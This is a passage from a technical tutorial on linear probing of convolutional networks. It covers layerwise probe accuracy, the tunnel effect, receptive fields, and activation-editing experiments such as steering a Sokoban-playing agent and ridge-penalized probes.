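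A more direct test would be to reduce the channel averages at every stage to 256 principal components and refit the probes. If stage 4 still scored close to 69 percent, the extra inputs would explain little of the rise.

### Networks trained without class labels

In networks that learn from images without class labels, probe accuracy often peaks in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues trained an AlexNet as a split-brain autoencoder, in which one half predicts an image's color from its lightness and the other half predicts lightness from color. They used probes for the ImageNet classes to compare it with AlexNets trained on other tasks. The table gives accuracies in percent.

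| Training task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify ImageNet photographs | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| Split-brain autoencoder | 17.7 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 | 32.8 |
| Predict color from lightness | 12.5 | 25.4 | 32.4 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| Reassemble shuffled pieces | 19.2 | 30.1 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 28.3 |
| Fill in missing regions | 14.1 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

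Each probe had about 9,000 features, so probe size can't explain why accuracy keeps rising through the last layer only in the network trained on classes. The likely reason is that late layers specialize in the training task. A colorization network can use the fact that an object is a school bus to color it yellow, but its last layers still have to produce colors. The jigsaw network's last layers have to produce an arrangement of pieces, and its probe accuracy falls 6.4 points from its peak.

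Goyal and colleagues found the same drop in a deeper network. Their jigsaw-trained ResNet-50 reached a probe accuracy of 41.2 percent on the scene classes of Places after stage 3 and 34.4 percent after stage 4.

They also trained AlexNet on the jigsaw task with more images, which helps to distinguish specialization from insufficient training. Increasing the training set from 1.28 million ImageNet photographs to 14 million raised probe accuracy for the ImageNet classes from 36.5 to 38.7 percent at layer 3, but lowered it from 29.2 to 27.5 percent at layer 5. If layer 5's lower accuracy were due only to a lack of data, it should have risen too.

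### Labels the network never trained on

Specialization also affects networks trained on class labels, if the probe uses different classes from those in training. An ImageNet-trained AlexNet peaks at layer 4 on scene labels. Goyal and colleagues also tested the reverse, a scene-trained network probed on ImageNet labels. These are their accuracies at layers 4 and 5.

| Network trained on | Probed for ImageNet classes | Probed for Places classes |
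|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.0 → 49.6 | 39.2 → 38.0 |
| Places | 40.9 → 37.3 | 43.5 → 44.8 |

For each network, probe accuracy rises from layer 4 to layer 5 on its own classes and falls on the other network's classes. The architecture and probe size are the same throughout, so they can't explain the drop. The difficulty of one dataset can't explain it either, because the drop occurs on both datasets.

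Specialization can also appear as a smaller rise in probe accuracy. From stage 3 to stage 4, accuracy on Places rose 1.7 points for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 7.6 points for the Places-trained one. The first network's curve alone would not reveal the specialization.

To see why, suppose a late layer gave every dog photograph identical features. The network could still recognize dogs perfectly, but no probe on that layer could tell a dog on a beach from a dog in a kitchen. Large classifiers trained until they make no errors on their training images come close to this state, which researchers call neural collapse. The features of each class shrink toward a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Researchers first described neural collapse in the last layer before the classifier, but *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) cites evidence of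 similar geometry across several of the final layers.

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) found signs of the same specialization without probes. They grouped images by edge density, color warmth and texture, then measured what share of an image's ten nearest neighbors in a layer belonged to one of its groups. In early layers of all four models, the share was more than 48 percent, compared with about 15 percent by chance. It fell markedly in the late layers of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional classifier, and of a transformer trained on the same task, but stayed high in DINOv2, a transformer trained without class labels.

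Probes for unfamiliar labels don't always do best at earlier layers. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) reports that probes for texture classes did best at the deepest tested layer in every model except one, which was trained to predict the next pixel. The study tested only three layers per model, though, so it could easily have missed a peak slightly before the end. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) divided VGG-19 into five parts and probed each on CIFAR-10 with a nonlinear classifier. Accuracy was typically highest one or two parts before the end, but only slightly lower at the end.

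### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) study networks much larger than their task requires. They divide such a network into an extractor, whose layers raise probe accuracy, and a tunnel, whose layers add little. The tunnel starts at the layer where the probe reaches 95 percent of the network's final accuracy. For VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, that is layer 7 of 19.

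The features keep changing inside the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which a layer's features vary by a non-negligible amount, and found that this number fell to about ten, the number of classes. The features of images in the same class also moved closer together. These changes barely affect the accuracy of a probe for those ten classes, since the classes are already separable. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* points out that once probe accuracy levels off, all the remaining layers look identical by this measure.

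Probes for new labels do detect the changes. When Masarczyk and colleagues probed the CIFAR-10 networks for ten CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and then declined.

Removing or replacing layers can hurt a trained network even where the probe accuracy curve is flat. Resetting the tunnel layers of VGG-19 to their initial weights made the network much less accurate, presumably because the final classifier depends on the features those layers produce. But the task itself didn't require the extra layers, since shorter VGG networks trained from scratch did about as well as the original if they had at least as many layers as its extractor.

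The length of a tunnel can also depend heavily on the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 95 to 98 percent leaves the start of VGG-19's tunnel at layer 7, but moves the start of ResNet-34's tunnel on CIFAR-10 from layer 20 to layer 29. Probe accuracy seems to rise slowly over those nine layers, so dividing ResNet-34 into two parts is rather arbitrary.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how common tunnels are, using 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes. For each of eight new datasets, they calculated

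r = 100 × (accuracy at the last layer before the output) / (accuracy at the best layer).

An r of 100 means that accuracy doesn't decline before the output. Averaged over the datasets, r was below 80 for 39 of the networks and at least 95 for only four. Several design choices had a large effect on r.

| Change | Average r before | Average r after |
|---|---|---|
| Train on 100 CIFAR classes instead of 10 | 35.8 | 73.4 |
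| Add random crops and flips to training | 64.3 | 78.4 |
| Deepen a VGG-style network from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2 | 69.4 |
| Remove the first two pooling steps, with 32×32 images | 64.9 | 84.4 |

The tunnel effect is therefore strongest in the small experiments where researchers first found it. Among published networks trained on ImageNet, the average r was 96 for ConvNeXt and 82 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's r varied greatly with the labels. It was 99.8 for STL-10, a set of ten common object classes, but only 37 for aircraft models, where accuracy was 46 percent at the best layer and 17 percent at the last.

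The ResNet-50 figures may exaggerate the decline. Harun and colleagues attached a probe to every convolution, which in ResNet-50 puts the probes inside the residual branches, where scores can be misleadingly low. In ConvNeXt, each block has only one probe, at its opening 7×7 convolution, whose input still contains everything the skip connection carries. Probing block outputs would give a fairer comparison.

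The two groups also disagree about whether tunnel layers learn anything specific to a task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving its layers after each task. Combining the first task's extractor with the second task's tunnel barely changed accuracy on the first task, which went from 92.0 to 92.5 percent. Harun and colleagues did the same with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell from 74.4 to 54.3 percent. Layers on a nearly flat part of the curve can therefore be task-specific.

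### Image size and the receptive field

The depth at which a convolutional network's probe accuracy curve flattens also depends on the size of the input images. In *Size Matters*, Richter and colleagues trained the standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three input sizes. The original images are 32×32 pixels, so enlarging them adds no detail.

| Input size | Network accuracy (percent) | Where probe accuracy rises |
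|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 84.64 | Mostly in the first two thirds of the layers |
| 224×224 | 92.79 | Throughout the network |
| 1024×1024 | 86.77 | Mostly in the second half |

Richter and colleagues also tested image size separately from object size by placing the 32×32 photographs at random positions on a black 160×160 canvas. The probe curve looked much like the one for 32×32 inputs, with a flat stretch at the end. When they enlarged the photographs to 160×160, accuracy improved across the layers in a very different pattern. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the object's size in pixels, and input size is only a rough guide to that.

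In VGG networks, which have no skip connections, the receptive field predicts where probe accuracy stops rising. The receptive field of VGG-16 is 32 pixels wide after the sixth convolution and 40 after the seventh. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so the eighth convolution is the first whose input comes from a layer with a receptive field larger than the image. Richter and colleagues call this the border layer, and probe accuracy stopped rising around the border layer in all the VGG networks they tested.

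They also fitted separate probes at every position of VGG-16's feature maps. At the eighth convolution, probes at the four central positions already matched the accuracy of the whole network. In later layers the outer positions caught up, until each position alone was as accurate as the average of all of them. Spreading class information that is already present to more positions does little to improve a probe that takes the whole map as input.

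This probably explains much of the tunnel effect in VGG networks. VGG-19 has the same first seven convolutions as VGG-16, and its tunnel on CIFAR-10 starts at layer 7, where the receptive field becomes larger than the image. It also fits the effect of pooling that Harun and colleagues measured, because each pooling step makes the receptive field grow faster in later layers. In their 11-layer network, the receptive field exceeds 32 pixels at the seventh of its ten convolutions, but only at the tenth if the first two pooling steps are removed. On 32×32 images, the version with all its pooling steps had a tunnel from layer 7 onward, and the version without the first two had none.

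But the receptive field can't be the only cause. Masarczyk and colleagues also found tunnels in fully connected networks, where every unit of the first layer receives the whole image. In those networks, the tunnel began at layer 4 regardless of depth.

Richter and colleagues found that the rule also fails for residual networks. Skip connections carry features with small receptive fields past the border layer, so later layers can still combine them in new ways. In ResNet-50, the receptive field exceeds 224 pixels at block 11, where Alain and Bengio measured a probe error of 62 percent. The remaining five blocks halved that error.

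A flat stretch at the end of the probe curve can still be a sign that a residual network doesn't suit its images. Richter and colleagues compared the standard ResNet-18, whose receptive field is 413 pixels wide, with a version adapted to small images, whose receptive field is 109 pixels wide. On 32×32 photographs, the adapted version's probe curve rose steadily to the end, and its accuracy was 91.95 percent, compared with 84.61 percent for the standard version.

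### Layers that a skip connection bypasses

Probes can also reveal layers that contribute nothing. In Alain and Bengio's 128-layer MNIST digit classifier, these were the half of the layers that a skip connection bypassed. Without that connection, a network this deep would normally fail to train.

Alain and Bengio expected the second half to become useful first and didn't know whether the first half would follow. After 2,000 training batches, probes found no useful signal in the bypassed first half, although its weights weren't zero. The training loss didn't show this. At that point the network was effectively half as deep as it looked, though the first half might have become useful with longer training.

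In a network with a skip connection from the input to a later layer, probe accuracy can be low throughout the bypassed layers and then jump where the connection rejoins. Someone who saw only the jump might credit it to the layer at that point, even though the information came directly from the input.

### Jumps between neighboring layers

Mahaut and Baroni found much less regular accuracy curves in ConvNeXt. They trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each of many ImageNet classes at every layer. For pizza, an extreme case, accuracy reached 100 percent early in the network, fell to 50 percent for a few layers, and then repeatedly jumped up again. Accuracy also peaked at different layers for different classes. They concluded that ConvNeXt's layers specialize in different subjects.

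That conclusion seems premature. The probes used the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images per class, and only a tenth was held out for testing. This leaves about five test images of pizza, so a few changed predictions could change the score a lot. The curves for two transformers were smoother under the same test, so noise can't be the whole explanation. An unsuitable learning rate at some of ConvNeXt's layers could also contribute, and standardizing the features would test this.

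ConvNeXt's accuracy rose far more smoothly with depth when ordinary probes covered all the classes of CIFAR-100, Food-101 or STL-10. Averaging over many classes could hide real specialization, but it also removes much of the noise.

### Diagnosing a curve

A small dip or rise is worth explaining only if it is larger than the noise. When two probes are tested on the same images, their accuracy differs only because of images that one classifies correctly and the other doesn't. If only the first probe is right on b of the N images and only the second is right on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/N. For example, if b = 600, c = 500 and N = 10,000, the difference is 1 point and the standard error is 0.33 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 0.6 points at 77 percent accuracy, and the difference would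 look like noise.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat stretch at the end | The probe has reached its ceiling | Plot cross-entropy as well as accuracy |
| | Late layers compress the classes | Probe for new labels, and count the directions in which features vary |
| | The receptive field has outgrown the object | Retrain with enlarged images and see whether the flat stretch moves |
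| Flat stretch at the start | The object is much larger than the early receptive fields | Retrain with smaller images |
| | Global average pooling hides what early layers encode | Refit with a nested grid |
| Dip at one layer | The probe reads from inside a residual branch | Probe the block's output |
| | The fit hasn't converged | Standardize the features and compare training losses from several runs |
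| Peak before the end | Late layers specialize in the training task | Probe for the classes the network trained on |
| | The later probes have too few images for their size | Refit with half the training images and see whether the peak moves |
| Sudden jump | The number of channels has increased | Reduce both layers to the same number of components |
| | A skip connection has rejoined | Probe its source and the bypassed layers |

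Several of these explanations can be true at once. If a probe for bird species peaks at stage 3 of ResNet-50 while a probe for the ImageNet classes keeps rising, specialization is the most likely reason. If both fall at stage 4, the probe's fit or the tap point is the more likely cause, because the network's own classifier works well on that stage's averaged activations. A falling score doesn't show whether the information is gone or only harder to decode linearly, as with the threat scores in AlphaZero's later blocks. If a nonlinear probe can recover the property, the information is still present.

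A researcher looking for the best layer for a new task should choose it on validation images, like any other setting, because the more layers are compared, the more luck can raise the top score. Searching every layer may also be unnecessary. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that a single tap point fixed in advance gave 86 percent of the improvement available from the best combination of layer and module. That result is for transformers, and the curves above suggest that in convolutional networks the best fixed choice would depend on the training task and the size of the images.

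## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

To test whether a network uses a property that a probe has found, researchers can change the activations along the probe's direction and observe the output. One of the most detailed such tests on a convolutional network involved the Sokoban-playing agent mentioned earlier.

### How probe and network can part ways

A layer can contain information that barely affects the output. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested classifiers on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 gave a cat with elephant skin a 63.9 percent probability of being an Indian elephant. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that linear probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified shape in images of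 this kind with 77.9 percent accuracy and texture with 65.6 percent. Shape was easier to decode, even though ImageNet networks classify mainly by texture.

In ResNet-50, probes predicted shape less accurately from the channel averages of the last feature map than from the map itself. Averaging discards where each channel responded, so some of the information about shape was probably in the spatial arrangement of the responses. The network's classifier receives only the averages, so it can't use that information.

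A probe can also rely on a confounder, as in the experiments by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, which makes interventions harder to interpret. If a cow probe has mostly learned to detect grass, and removing the probe's direction makes the network worse at recognizing cows, the network may have been relying on the grass.

A probe can also score poorly on a property that the network does use. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output classifier to divide numbers modulo 97. The classifier was about 95 percent accurate, but a linear probe on the same hidden states was only about 20 percent accurate. The linear probe also succeeded in some training runs, where the network arranged the numbers in a circle.

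ResNet-50's final classifier is linear, so any object classes it recognizes must be linearly decodable from its input. Earlier layers feed into further ReLU layers, which can use information that isn't linearly decodable. A probe on global-average-pooled stage 3 activations can also miss a property that depends on position, even though the next convolutions receive the whole feature map.

### How later layers read the map

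After ResNet-50's last block, a GAP probe has the same form as the network's own classifier. If z is the list of 2,048 channel averages, the network gives class k the score

s_k = u_k · z + b_k.

Adding a vector δ to z changes this score by exactly u_k · δ, so a researcher can calculate the effect of any edit without running the network. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax output unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. With 1,000 classes there are at most 999 independent differences, which leaves at least 2,048 − 999 = 1,049 independent directions in which an edit changes no class probability. A probe may perfectly decode a property from these directions even though they have no effect on the classifier's output.

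ResNet-50 averages the map over all positions only after the last block. The block after stage 3 applies convolutions and ReLUs to the unpooled map, so the effect of an edit depends on where it is and on what else is active there. For example, a later channel that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) from two channels with values between 0 and 1 doesn't respond to changes in a at positions where b is zero. A GAP probe's score at stage 3 therefore describes a quantity that the network doesn't compute, and finding the effect of an edit requires running the remaining layers.

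### Removing, adding and swapping

Let h be the list of channel values at one position and v the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one. The component of h along v is v · h. Three edits to h are common.

| Edit | New activations | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | h − (v · h)v | Whether the output depends on this component |
| Addition | h + αv | Whether more of it changes the output as expected |
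| Swap | h + (v · h′ − v · h)v, where h′ comes from another input | Whether the other input's value is enough to shift the output toward that input's |

The procedure is the same for all three:

1. Run the network on an image up to the tap point.
2. Edit the map at chosen positions, such as those that cover an object, or at all of them.
3. Run the remaining layers and record how the output changes.
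4. Repeat with random directions, changing the activations by the same amount.

The last step matters because any large enough change can disrupt a network. Removing a random direction is usually too weak a control. In stage 3, a random direction accounts for only 1/1,024 of the squared length of h on average, and the probe's direction may account for much more. A fairer control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the one subtracted in the real edit.

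After a ReLU, the average of v · h is generally not zero, so removing the component by setting it to zero can give it an unusual value. Setting it to its average over the dataset also removes the differences between images, but typically changes the activations less. TCAV scores are based on the effect of adding an infinitesimal amount of v, so they can miss effects that appear only with larger changes.

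Removing one direction may not remove the concept. Suppose again that one feature is the concept plus noise and a second is the same noise alone. The classifier's weights are proportional to (1, −1), but images with and without the concept differ on average by (1, 0). Removing the classifier's direction leaves an average difference of (½, ½), so a new probe can still partly detect the concept. Removing the direction of the average difference instead makes the two averages equal. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero at zero weights. Because the cross-entropy is convex, zero weights minimize it, so no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than guessing.

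*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) ranks concepts by how much they matter for choosing between two classes, such as beagle and English foxhound, and checks the ranking by deleting concepts from an image classifier's activations. To delete several concepts at once, it projects out the whole space that their directions span, because subtracting each projection separately would remove any overlap twice. The method can also delete a concept from a compressed description of the activations and then reconstruct them, but the reconstruction loses information, so the paper also edits the activations directly.

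Removal experiments became well known through language models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) repeatedly fitted a linear classifier to BERT's activations and removed the directions it found, until a new classifier did barely better than guessing the most common label. Removing the directions for fine-grained parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1 to 12.3 percent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5 percent.

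A probe could detect the ends of phrases with 83.1 percent accuracy, but removing that information slightly improved word prediction, from 94.0 to 94.3 percent. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the property's importance, though six is a small sample.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether removing a property had destroyed other information. They gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered for most properties but reached only 73.8 percent for grammatical dependencies, so that edit had removed more than intended. The PCA projection described earlier also removed directions from image classifiers, but it selected them by variance rather than by concept.

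### Undoing the pooling

A GAP probe's direction describes a change in channel averages, and many different changes to the map produce the same averages. Take again the stage 3 channel that is 9.8 at one position and zero elsewhere, with an average of 0.05. A later filter computes ReLU(x − 1) from it at every position and gives 8.8 at the active one. Each of these edits doubles the average:

| Edit | Channel values afterwards | Later filter's output |
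|---|---|---|
| Add 0.05 at every position | 9.85 once, 0.05 elsewhere | 8.85 once |
| Multiply the channel by 2 | 19.6 once, 0 elsewhere | 18.6 once |
| Add 9.8 at another position | 9.8 twice, 0 elsewhere | 8.8 twice |

The GAP probe's score is the same in all three cases, but the later filter barely responds to the first edit. Adding the same amount everywhere is the smallest possible change measured by squared differences, so it is a natural default but can easily have little effect on later layers. Multiplying keeps the pattern of activity and never produces negative values, but it can't activate a channel that is zero everywhere.

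Removing v is similarly ambiguous. Projecting out v at every position removes the component entirely. Subtracting only the component's average across positions from every position also brings the GAP score to its baseline, but later convolutions can still use the differences between positions.

After ResNet-50's last block, edits that change the channel averages equally have the same effect on the output. At earlier layers their effects can differ, so it's best to try more than one edit. If labels exist for individual positions, a 1×1 probe avoids this problem because its direction already applies to each position.

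### Steering an agent that plays Sokoban

Bush and colleagues studied whether an agent that plays Sokoban plans ahead. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

The network has three recurrent convolutional layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer stores an 8×8×32 map, with one position for every square of the board. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both concepts have five classes, the four directions and "never". The labels came from the agent's later moves, with about 107,000 moves for training and 26,000 for testing.

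These are the macro F1 scores of the probes:

| Input to the probe | Agent path, 1×1 | Agent path, 3×3 | Box path, 1×1 | Box path, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Including the neighboring squares in the probe's input raises its score by 1 to 8 points when it reads the activations, but by 24 to 27 points when it reads the raw board. Because the network stores most of the information about the plan for each square at the matching position in its activations, Bush and colleagues could edit the plan square by square.

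They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the 1×1 probe's weight vector for "never" at the squares of the short route on every step. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had moved there. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from randomly initialized probes, scaled to a similar length.

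| Layer edited | Agent path, trained probe | Agent path, random | Box path, trained probe | Box path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained directions worked far better than the random ones in most cases, which is strong evidence that the agent uses these representations to choose its route. The evidence is weakest for box paths at layer 1, where the gap is 25 points and the random results have a standard deviation of 14.

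The random probes have surprisingly high success rates, perhaps because disrupting the short route is sometimes enough when there is only one alternative. Each rate is an average over five random probes, and for agent paths the standard deviations are 33 to 38 points. With averages near 30 percent, a spread that wide means at least one random probe at each layer succeeded in more than half of the levels, so a single random probe would have been a very unreliable control.

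Bush and colleagues also tried edits that should help the agent. They made 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor, and the agent solved none of them without extra time to compute. Adding the right directions to its plan let it solve some of these levels immediately. Disruption is a less likely explanation here, because damaging a network rarely makes it solve puzzles. The effect depended on the layer. At layer 2, editing the agent's path worked well, but editing only the box's path did no better than random directions.

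### Good probes that barely steer

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes similar tests on a separately trained agent with the same architecture. The edits there raise the probe's score to a chosen value with the smallest possible change. If w is the unscaled weight vector and α the target score, the new activations are

h + w × max(0, α − w · h) / ‖w‖².

If the score is already above α, the edit changes nothing. For probes with several directions, the edit also sets the scores of the other classes to zero. The tests used difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones.

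| Probe | F1 score (percent) | Edits that changed the move as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best case, an edit counts as successful if it works for any of the three alternative directions without obviously trapping a box. The probe for the next box decodes its property slightly better than the agent-direction probe does, but edits based on either probe have little effect on the agent's moves.

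Much of the difference from the 90 percent success rates for agent paths probably comes from how much each edit changed. Bush and colleagues changed the whole short route, while these edits changed only the square where the box, target or agent was. The paper suggests that activations at other squares still contained contradictory information. When the edits stopped, the agent usually returned to a better plan. A weak result may therefore mean that the researcher changed too little of a plan spread over many positions.

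In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found a simpler representation in this second agent. They inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state and found that individual channels encode parts of the plan. For example, if a "box right" channel is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box right from there. Twenty channels track box movements, ten track the agent's own movements, and another 29 combine several directions.

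To test whether the network uses these 59 path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. This removed the long-term plan but kept the activations closer to normal than setting them to zero would have. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 10.5 percent when they erased the other 37 channels instead, and by 41.3 percent when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels.

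Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing along the probes' directions. For box movements, the success rate was 86.3 percent with channels and 82.5 percent with the earlier probe. For agent movements, the rates were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The probe figures match the best-case results in the table, which came from the hardest levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues generally used medium ones. Because of this mismatch, the small difference for box movements may mean little, but the difference for agent movements is large enough to take seriously.

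### Why an unpenalized probe can point the wrong way

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain how a probe can decode a quantity very accurately and still find a direction with almost no effect. They tested transformers, but their derivation applies to linear regression on any layer.

First subtract the averages from the activations and the target, and describe the activations by their principal components. These are uncorrelated, so the regression can choose each component's weight separately. For a component with value z_j on example j and a target f_j, the best weight w minimizes

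Σⱼ (w z_j − f_j)² + λw².

This is ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. The derivative with respect to w is 2 Σⱼ z_j(w z_j − f_j) + 2λw. Setting it to zero and dividing by the number of examples, n, gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the component and the target. (The errors are summed here, so λ/n plays the role that λ had in the earlier formula with an average loss.)

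Even a component unrelated to the target has some covariance with it in a finite sample, typically σ_z σ_f / √n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Without a penalty, dividing this covariance by the component's variance gives a weight of about σ_f / (σ_z √n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so the weight shrinks toward zero instead.

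Here is an example with 10,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1:

| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ/n = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the network | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Unrelated to the target | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 |

The unrelated component changes the unpenalized probe's predictions by only about 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, so the probe still decodes well. But its direction is 87 degrees away from the component the network uses. If two inputs differ by 1 in that component, swapping along the probe's direction would change it by only about 0.0025. The penalized probe's direction is almost exactly aligned with the component the network uses.

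Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model, with 8,000 prompts about people born in the 20th century. They fitted probes for the birth year to 4,096 activations, then swapped the component along each probe's direction between two people. If the model uses that direction, the decade it predicts for the first person should move to the second person's decade. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted decade after the swap and the second person's decade.

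| Direction | Error in decoding birth year | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained on the results of swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The unpenalized probe decoded best, but its intervention loss was the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halved the loss, and its direction was within 26 degrees of the one trained on swaps, compared with 85 degrees for the unpenalized probe. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by intervention loss, so the ridge probe benefited from some causal data. Even the best directions left a substantial loss and so gave only partial control.

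The variance along the ridge probe's direction was 3.83, compared with 25,570 along the largest principal component, so the probe's direction wasn't simply the one with the most variance. Too strong a penalty made the interventions worse again.

Testing on held-out data revealed the problem with the unpenalized probe in Llama-2, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new prompts, but not in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. In the small transformer, the unpenalized probe decoded new sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but swapping its direction still had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by intervention loss, not by decoding accuracy.

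### What should carry over to feature maps

Flattened feature maps are likely to have many directions along which activations vary little, because neighboring positions are so similar. An unpenalized regression probe could put large weights of opposite sign on neighbors and so point mostly along these low-variance directions. Global average pooling removes differences between positions, but some combinations of channels can still have low variance. Small datasets make the problem worse, because noise covariances shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images.

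*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that concept activation vectors from classifiers are sensitive to the penalty strength and the random seed, especially when there is little data, and recommends pattern-based directions instead. The ridge formula connects the two approaches because its weights become proportional to the covariances as λ grows. For a yes-or-no concept, the vector of covariances points in the same direction as the Pattern-CAV, which is the difference between the two groups' averages.

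Standardizing the features can undo the protection. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the features are uncorrelated, the penalty divides all their weights by the same factor, 1 + λ/n. On the original scale, the quiet component in the example would still have 20 times the weight of the useful one. Standardizing is a sensible default for measuring accuracy, but for interventions it may be better to divide all features by the same number, which keeps their relative sizes.

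These predictions come from the algebra, not from results on convolutional networks. The derivation is for regression with squared error, while most probes for image classes are logistic. Emneby and colleagues suggest intervention-based tuning of logistic probes as a next step.

### When an edit misleads

Any edit can produce activations that never occur naturally in the network. For instance, adding a direction with negative weights after a ReLU can push channels below zero. In both Sokoban studies, edits that were too strong stopped working, and in the second study they sometimes caused random moves. It helps to test several strengths and to compare v · h after the edit with its range on ordinary images.

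Swaps avoid extreme values along the chosen direction, but they can still produce unnatural combinations of features. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues that such edits can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. Suppose feature x₁ tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output, and x₂ affects the output but is always zero on real inputs. If an input with x₁ = 0 is given the value along the direction (1, 1)/√2 from an input with x₁ = 1, its features (x₁, x₂) change from (0, 0) to (½, ½). The output changes because x₂ is now active, even though the network never used x₁.

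A ridge probe would give x₂ no weight, because x₂ never varies in the data. A direction trained on the results of swaps could easily include x₂, so such directions aren't always a reliable standard for judging probes.

Edits that don't change the network's performance are even harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that such a result doesn't prove the removed information was unused, because the network may have a redundant copy or another way to compute the answer. Suppose two channels are both 1 when a concept is present, and the network responds if their sum exceeds 0.5. A probe with an L1 penalty might use only the first channel, and removing that channel doesn't change the response. A probe with an L2 penalty weights both channels equally, so removing its direction sets both to zero and stops the response.

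In ResNet-50, an edit inside a residual branch can fail to remove a property because the skip connection still carries the information. Editing a block's output affects everything that later layers receive, but those layers may reconstruct the property from what remains. If new probes fitted to later layers after the edit can decode the property, the removal was incomplete.

Accuracy may also be too coarse a measure, since a class score can fall considerably without changing the top prediction. It's better to record the scores and to try the same procedure on a property known to affect the output. If removing that property has a clear effect and removing the probed one has none, even after several rounds of removal at all positions, it becomes plausible that the network doesn't use the probed property. This conclusion would apply only to the layer and images tested.
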